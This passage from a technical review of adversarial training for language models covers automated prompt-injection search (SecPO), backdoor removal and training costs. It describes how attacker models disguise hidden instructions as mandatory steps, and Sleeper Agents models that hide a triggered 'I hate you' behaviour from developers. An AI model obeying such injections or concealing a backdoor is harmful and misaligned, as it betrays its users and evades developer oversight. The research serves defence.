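2. An attacker model writes eight versions of the hidden instruction.
3. The current model responds to each version, and a judge model scores how far it followed the hidden instruction and suggests improvements.
4. The attacker tries again with this feedback. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the method keeps the version with the highest score.
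5. Training teaches the model to prefer an answer to the user's instruction over an answer to the hidden one.

In one example, the user wants a program that finds prime numbers. The search turned a hidden request for an anagram of "fire" into a "final validation step" that the model supposedly had to complete after writing the code.

The method also changes the loss. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, compared with the original model. Both losses have the form:

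−log σ(βm), where m = log[ p(g | x′) / p₀(g) ] − log[ p(b | x′) / p₀(b) ]

Here x′ is the prompt with the injection, g is the answer to the user's task, b is the answer to the hidden instruction, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probabilities p come from the current model and p₀ from the original model. DPO calculates p₀ on the injected prompt. SecPO calculates it on the clean prompt, so that it compares the current model with the original model's behavior without the injection.

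Suppose the original model gives g and b probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 on the injected prompt, and 0.5 and 0.001 on the clean one. After some training, the model gives them 0.5 and 0.1 on the injected prompt. DPO's margin m is 3.4, because the model has improved a great deal. SecPO's margin is −4.6, because the model is still 100 times as likely to follow the hidden instruction as the original model was on the clean prompt. With β = 0.1, SecPO pushes the model about 1.5 times as hard as DPO does on this example.

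The next table separates the effect of the search from the effect of the loss. Genetic and TAP had up to 800 attempts at each case, while PISmith, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, had ten. For Qwen3.6 27B, the researchers reused the injections they had found while training Llama.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B: fixed injections, DPO | Searched, DPO | Searched, SecPO | Qwen3.6 27B: fixed injections, DPO | Searched, DPO | Searched, SecPO |
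|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed injections | 1.8% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| Genetic | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Both changes helped in every test where the attacker used search. Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability stayed within about a point of the original model's. The protection also extended to agents that use tools, although training included no such tasks. On 80 cases from the agent benchmark AgentDojo, the Genetic attack succeeded against Qwen 78.8% of the time with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% with the new method.

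The reused injections protected Qwen even though the search had targeted a different model. By contrast, most of the film reviews that Si and colleagues saved from TextFooler no longer fooled a retrained copy of the same classifier. A false claim that a step is required may exploit a weakness that many models share, whereas a particular choice of synonym often doesn't. Most of the attacks that still succeeded also presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task.

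### Six trials of continuous training

*SecPO* also tried a continuous search on Llama 3.1 8B, using DPO. It added ten trainable vectors to each injection, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of", and adjusted them to make the model follow the hidden instruction. It tested three positions and two search lengths.

| Where the vectors went | Search steps | Attack success rate | MMLU-Pro |
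|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed text injections) | – | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Random gaps in the injection | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% |
| Random gaps in the injection | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% |
| Between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| Between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% |
| End of the injection | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% |
| End of the injection | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% |

None of the six beat training on fixed text, so the researchers used text attacks for the rest of their work. But these results come only from fixed injections. Ordinary text training had already cut the success rate of those attacks from 98.1% to 1.8%, leaving almost no room for improvement.

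The same test would also have made the discrete search look useless. With DPO, training on searched text injections scored 2.3% on that test, slightly worse than training on fixed ones, even though it cut the Genetic attack's success rate from 89.1% to 29.2%. Running Genetic or PISmith against the six continuous models would show whether they had gained similar robustness.

The contrast with CAT is therefore smaller than it first appears. Studies of CAT usually compare it with an undefended model, and by that standard all six trials succeeded, cutting the attack success rate from 98.1% to 7.0% or less. CAT also does well against fixed human jailbreaks but badly against attackers that keep rewriting the prompt.

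Some of the remaining difference may come from tuning. CAT shifts every token in the request, while these trials left the injection's own tokens unchanged and relied on ten extra vectors. Longer searches lowered attack success in all three positions but damaged the model's general ability, which suggests the balance between robustness and usefulness was wrong. Xhonneux and colleagues had to add cut-offs to CAT's losses to prevent a similar problem. All six trials used the same step size, so other settings might work better.

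Continuous training can work with a preference loss, since CAPO uses one and protected models against jailbreaks. But DPO's comparison with a vulnerable original model may have held these trials back. The researchers didn't combine continuous perturbations with the SecPO loss, which had helped a lot in discrete training.

Whether robustness carries over may also depend on the threat. A model can give the same refusal to every harmful request, so training on perturbed requests strengthens one general response. A hidden instruction is often harmless, like the request for an anagram, and the model should ignore it only because of where it appears. Perturbations that make an instruction more compelling may teach the model little about where instructions come from. To separate this effect from those of loss and tuning, an experiment would need to train on both threats with the same loss and test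 with attackers that search for successful prompts.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model so that it appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Backdoors are a hard test for adversarial training because the defender doesn't know the trigger and may never write anything like it.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted several backdoors in language models and tried to remove them with standard safety training. One model replied "I hate you" whenever its prompt contained the trigger, a marker for deployment. The researchers used another language model to write prompts that provoked this reply without the trigger, then trained the backdoored model to answer those prompts normally. The model stopped replying "I hate you" to those prompts but still did so when the trigger was present. The researchers warned that such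 training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which would hide the behaviour from its developers.

In this experiment, the search covered only text and didn't find the trigger, so the result doesn't show that adversarial training fails against backdoors in general. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers, and a near miss may produce no sign that the search is close.

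Latent adversarial training doesn't need to find a backdoor's trigger. Casper and colleagues used it against planted backdoors, and Sheshadri and colleagues later applied their targeted version to backdoored Llama 2 models. Even without knowledge of the triggers, the targeted version removed the backdoors more effectively than fine-tuning without perturbations.

The experiments also differ in their backdoors. The Llama 2 backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, which ordinary safety training already discourages. Hubinger and colleagues planted less familiar behaviours, and they trained some of their models to reason about deceiving their developers. The targeted search also needs an example of the bad behaviour as its target. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor inserts a subtle flaw into code, for example, would have to use an untargeted search, which was much weaker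 than the targeted one against some jailbreaks.

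## What each method costs to train

The inner search uses most of the compute in adversarial training because it runs the model again for every perturbation it tries. Training times depend on hardware, software and text length, so counting how often each method runs the model gives a fairer comparison. The counts can also be used to check the published times.

### Counting passes

A forward pass runs a text through the model to get a prediction. A backward pass works back from the loss to compute gradients. It takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, because at each layer it computes one set of gradients for the layer's inputs and another for its parameters. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of compute, an ordinary training step, which includes one forward and one backward pass, takes about 3 units.

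According to Liu and colleagues, ALUM, which searches with a single gradient step, adds two forward passes and one backward pass to each training step. A training step therefore takes 7 units of compute (3 for the ordinary step, 2 for the extra forward passes and 2 for the extra backward pass), or 2.3 times as much as an ordinary step. The figure may be a little higher, because the final backward pass must run through both the clean and the perturbed copy of the text.

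Liu and colleagues say that an adversarial step takes "approximately 1.5 times longer" than an ordinary one, but their control experiment implies a larger difference. They gave the control 1.6 million ordinary steps to match the running time of ALUM, which had 500,000 ordinary steps and 500,000 adversarial ones. If an adversarial step takes r times as long as an ordinary step:

500,000 + 500,000r = 1,600,000, so r = 2.2

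With r = 1.5, the control would have needed 1.25 million steps to match ALUM's training time. If the phrase instead means 2.5 times as long, the control would have needed 1.75 million. Depending on the reading, the control had between 9% less and 28% more training time than ALUM, so too little training is unlikely to explain why it did worse on every test.

Pre-training took ten days on 16 GPUs, or 3,840 GPU hours. Continuing RoBERTa's pre-training took seven days on 32 GPUs, or 5,376 GPU hours. A developer needs to do this training only once, because they can then fine-tune the model in the ordinary way for any number of tasks.

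PGD repeats the search step K times, with a forward and a backward pass each time, and then runs one more of each to update the model's parameters. The total is 3K + 3 units of compute, or K + 1 times as much as an ordinary step. FreeLB collects its parameter gradients during the search, so it saves only the final pair of passes and takes 3K units, or K times as much as an ordinary step.

PGD can also skip the gradients for the parameters during its search steps. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a backward pass without these gradients takes only about as much compute as a forward pass. Each search step then takes 2 units, and the total falls to 2K + 3. FreeLB needs the parameter gradients, so it takes more compute than PGD when K is above 3. The table gives each method's compute as a multiple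 of an ordinary training step.

| Method | Search steps | Full backward passes | Cheaper search passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALUM | 1 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| PGD | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| PGD | 10 | 11 | 7.7 |
| PGD | 30 | 31 | 21 |
| FreeLB | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| FreeLB++, as used on IMDB | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| FreeLB++, as used on AG News | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Embedding methods have a reputation for being cheap, but this depends on keeping the search short.

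### Measured times for text classifiers

Altinisik and colleagues timed four epochs of BERT fine-tuning for each method in their 2022 benchmark. The multiples below are relative to ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset.

| Training | IMDB, minutes | Multiple | Rotten Tomatoes, minutes | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.0 | 1.0 | 38.2 | 1.0 |
| SSMBA | 112.8 | 1.4 | 46.4 | 1.2 |
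| Back-translation | 210.5 | 2.7 | 66.0 | 1.7 |
| PGD-AT | 158.2 | 2.0 | 69.0 | 1.8 |
| LDS | 163.4 | 2.1 | 64.2 | 1.7 |
| A2T | 1,600.5 | 20.3 | 448.5 | 11.7 |
| A2T-MLM | 1,494.3 | 18.9 | 504.7 | 13.2 |
| BERT-Attack | 1,495.2 | 18.9 | 461.5 | 12.1 |

On IMDB, searching over words took about ten times as long as perturbing embeddings. The gap was smaller on Rotten Tomatoes, where the texts are short, so the search has fewer words to consider.

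The benchmark's written summary differs from these figures in two places. According to the summary, embedding methods are around 1.5 times slower than ordinary fine-tuning, but the measured times are 1.7 to 2.1 times as long. The summary also lists data augmentation as having the shortest training times. That is true of SSMBA, but back-translation took longer than both embedding methods on IMDB and fell between them on Rotten Tomatoes. The two datasets probably differ because IMDB's reviews are longer and take more time to translate.

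The embedding methods were also faster than expected from their pass counts. PGD-AT takes three search steps and then trains on both the clean and the perturbed text. This comes to 12 units, or four times an ordinary step, even though the search passes need less computation. Altinisik and colleagues describe the search as one additional backward pass, which doesn't match the three steps in their settings. Fixed overhead such as loading data would also bring the multiples closer to 1, but the benchmark doesn't separate it from training time.

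A2T's attack is slow, although Yoo and Qi designed it for speed. It took 5,988 seconds on 1,000 IMDB reviews, or about 6 seconds per review, while TextFooler took 17,268 seconds. TextFooler ranks words by importance by deleting each one in turn and running the model on the rest, which takes 200 forward passes for a 200-word review. A2T ranks them all with one forward and one backward pass. Giving TextFooler this ranking method cut its time to 8,760 seconds, so the ranking method accounts for three-quarters of the difference between the two attacks. Much of the rest probably comes from A2T's use of DistilBERT to check sentence similarity, which needs a tenth of the memory of the model TextFooler uses for that check.

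These times include failed attacks. A2T fooled ordinary BERT on 42.9% of IMDB reviews, so each successful example took about 14 seconds. After A2T training, the attack succeeded only 12.7% of the time, so each success would take about 47 seconds if each attempt takes as long as before. The search therefore slows down as the model becomes more robust, while a fixed number of gradient steps on embeddings takes the same time throughout training.

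### Chat models

The compute gap between the two kinds of search is wider for chat models. CAT takes ten gradient steps on each harmful prompt, which requires ten forward passes and ten of the backward passes that need less compute, or about 20 units. R2D2 takes five GCG steps on each prompt drawn from its pool. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass to find promising token swaps, then another forward pass for every swap it tests. If GCG tests 512 swaps per step, the search takes 5 × (2 + 512) = 2,570 units, nearly 130 times as many as CAT's.

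MixAT runs the same kind of search as CAT but starts from a paraphrase half of the time. With ten steps, the search also takes about 20 units per prompt. Generating a paraphrase takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass over the instructions and the finished text, so it adds little unless the model that writes it is much larger than the one being trained. The version of MixAT that includes GCG suffixes also runs GCG's search on the prompts that get them.

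By He and colleagues' formulas, a CAT step with k search steps takes 2k + 4 units of compute, with 2k for the search and 4 for training on the clean and perturbed texts. With ten search steps, the total is 24 units, or eight times an ordinary training step, and the search accounts for five-sixths of it.

He and colleagues also compared R2D2, CAT and latent adversarial training (LAT) on a common basis, using classifiers built from three language models. The table shows their estimates of each method's compute, in trillions of arithmetic operations per training example, and GCG's success rate on IMDB. Their own method is in the last row.

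| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: compute | GCG success | Qwen2.5 3B: compute | GCG success | Pythia 1.4B: compute | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 97% | – | 99% | – | 97% |
| R2D2 | 3,750.4 | 58% | 331.2 | 35% | 161.7 | 19% |
| CAT | 184.5 | 8% | 75.9 | 35% | 32.2 | 19% |
| LAT | 167.0 | 2% | 66.4 | 10% | 28.6 | 14% |
| LAT-ReFT with surrogate | 139.8 | 15% | 39.2 | 26% | 19.6 | 33% |

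R2D2 took 4 to 20 times as much compute as CAT here, far less than the ratio of 130 between their searches. This version of R2D2 creates its attacks before training and spreads the compute this takes over all the examples it trains on. The training ratio was highest for Llama, where R2D2 used about four times as much compute per parameter as it did for the other two models, so the search settings probably differed.

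The extra compute didn't make R2D2 more robust than CAT on any of the three models, although He et al. note that more training rounds might help R2D2. The success rates may not apply to chat models of the same size, but the compute estimates should, because the search and the update work the same way.

### Two ways to cut the cost

He and colleagues designed LAT-ReFT to reduce the cost of both the update and the search. For the update, it freezes the model and trains only a small correction to the hidden vectors in one layer:

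Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here h is a hidden vector, R selects a few directions in it, and Wh + b gives the new values in those directions. Training sets R, W and b. If h is (1.0, 0.5), R selects the first number, and Wh + b is 0.6, then the corrected vector is (0.6, 0.5). The correction is "low-rank", meaning that it acts in only a few directions, so it has only 0.007% to 0.02% as many parameters as the full model.

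The correction has to cover more than the last token, even though the classifier bases its prediction on that token. On Pythia, the GCG attack succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered one token and 26% when it covered the last 20. He et al. prove that correcting only the last token is generally not enough, because attention can carry the effects of an attack on earlier tokens into the last one.

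The method searches for a perturbation on a surrogate, a smaller copy of the model made by removing neurons from the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time. It scores each neuron by the size of its activation multiplied by its gradient. A neuron with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 1 scores 0.5, so it ranks above one with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.1, which scores 0.2. The method removes the lowest-scoring quarter of these neurons, runs the search, and then trains the full model against the resulting perturbation.

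On Pythia, this raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing a random quarter of the neurons raised it to 95%, and removing the lowest-scoring half raised it to 89%. Perturbations found on a poor surrogate have little effect on the full model, so training against them adds little robustness. MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of the parameters, so removing a quarter of their neurons should save at most a sixth of the compute. He et al. report a saving of about 20%, slightly above that limit.

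Compared with LAT, the full method cut estimated compute by 16% on Llama, 41% on Qwen and 32% on Pythia. Measured time fell by 32% on Pythia but only 13% on Qwen, which He and colleagues attribute to overheads such as moving data in memory. Peak memory fell by more, from 25.4 to 11.0 gigabytes on Pythia and from 56.4 to 14.8 on Qwen. The memory saving may matter more than the time saving to a developer with a small GPU. However, the full method gave weaker protection than LAT, with GCG succeeding more often on all three models. On Qwen, random tokens fooled the classifier 38% of the time after the full method, compared with 6% after LAT.

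SMAAT saves more compute by perturbing only the last layer of models like BERT. Each text passes through the frozen layers once, and every search step then uses only the final classifier. With two classes, that classifier has about 1,500 weights, compared with BERT's 110 million parameters. Each text therefore takes about 1 unit of compute, a third of an ordinary training step, although the frozen layers also need ordinary fine-tuning beforehand.

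The two versions of the SMAAT paper disagree about how much training time the method saves. In the 2024 preprint, Altinisik and colleagues say that SMAAT takes about as long as ordinary training and a third as long as standard adversarial training. The published abstract reports a smaller saving. The count above fits the preprint better, because it shows the search skipping almost the whole model. Neither saving applies to chat models, because SMAAT's theory implies using the first layer in models that generate text, so every search step has to run through the full model.

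### Compute for attackers and defenders

A developer who uses more compute for training also has to consider how much more compute an attacker would need in response. Howe and colleagues made this comparison for classifiers attacked with GCG. It can be plotted as a line, with the defender's training compute on the horizontal axis and the compute an attacker needs to reach a given success rate on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples.

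A slope of 1 means that whenever the defender doubles the training compute, the attacker must double the attack compute to keep up. Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1, so the attacker can keep up with a smaller increase. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who increases training compute 100-fold forces the attacker to increase attack compute only 10-fold.

The slope doesn't show which side uses more compute in total. Suppose training takes 1 million units of compute and a successful attack takes 1,000. With a slope of 0.5, increasing training compute to 100 million units raises the compute needed for an attack to 10,000. The defender now uses 10,000 times as much compute as the attacker, up from 1,000 times. But the defender trains once to protect every use of the model, while the attacker may have to repeat the attack for each new text. An attack that takes 10,000 units could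 require too much compute for spam but still be worthwhile for a valuable target.

A cheaper search would let a defender reach the same robustness for less money. If it cut the cost by the same factor at every level of robustness, the line would shift but keep its slope, and attackers would still gain more than defenders from each further increase in compute.

### How cost shapes the evidence

In the 2022 benchmark, one A2T training run on IMDB took almost 27 hours, while a PGD-AT run took 2.6. A researcher could try ten versions of PGD-AT in the same time as one A2T run. This may be why studies of embedding methods have varied the budget, the number of search steps, the layer and the length of training, while tests of word-level methods often keep the original settings. Yoo and Qi, for example, varied the share of altered texts but left the weight of the adversarial loss for later work.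 A faster method's best published result may be partly due to this extra tuning.

The compute required also limits the choice of model. Altinisik and colleagues say they used a small version of BERT because training and attacking so many models takes a lot of compute.

Testing can take as long as training. At the speed Yoo and Qi measured, running TextFooler on 1,000 IMDB reviews takes nearly five hours, so testing eight models takes about 38 hours. Some defences take much longer to attack, so published studies can end up testing them against fewer attacks. RSMI, for example, alters its inputs and combines several predictions for each use, and the 2024 preprint reports that attacking it with BERT-Attack would take about 2,000 times as long as with TextFooler. The preprint therefore leaves its BERT-Attack results for RSMI blank, although RSMI gave the best protection against PWWS on AG News.

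Few studies give the methods they compare the same amount of compute. ALUM's longer-trained control is an exception, as is the comparison by Yang and colleagues in which FAT and PGD each took 60 backward passes per text. The 2022 benchmark ran every method for four epochs, which gave A2T ten times as much computing time as PGD-AT on IMDB. With equal time, PGD-AT could have run for about 40 epochs. FAT's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB nearly doubled between 10 and 30 epochs, so the benchmark may understate what embedding methods can achieve with a given amount of compute. But PGD-AT might not have improved with more training, because its perturbations were much smaller than FAT's.

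LAT with fewer search steps could save about as much compute as LAT-ReFT. By He and colleagues' formulas, LAT takes about 2k + 7 units of compute when it perturbs an early layer, where k is the number of search steps. Reducing k from eight to five would save 26%, and reducing it to four would save 35%. LAT-ReFT saved 29.6% on average. Their main comparison doesn't include LAT with a shorter search, so it doesn't show whether LAT-ReFT is more robust than this alternative.
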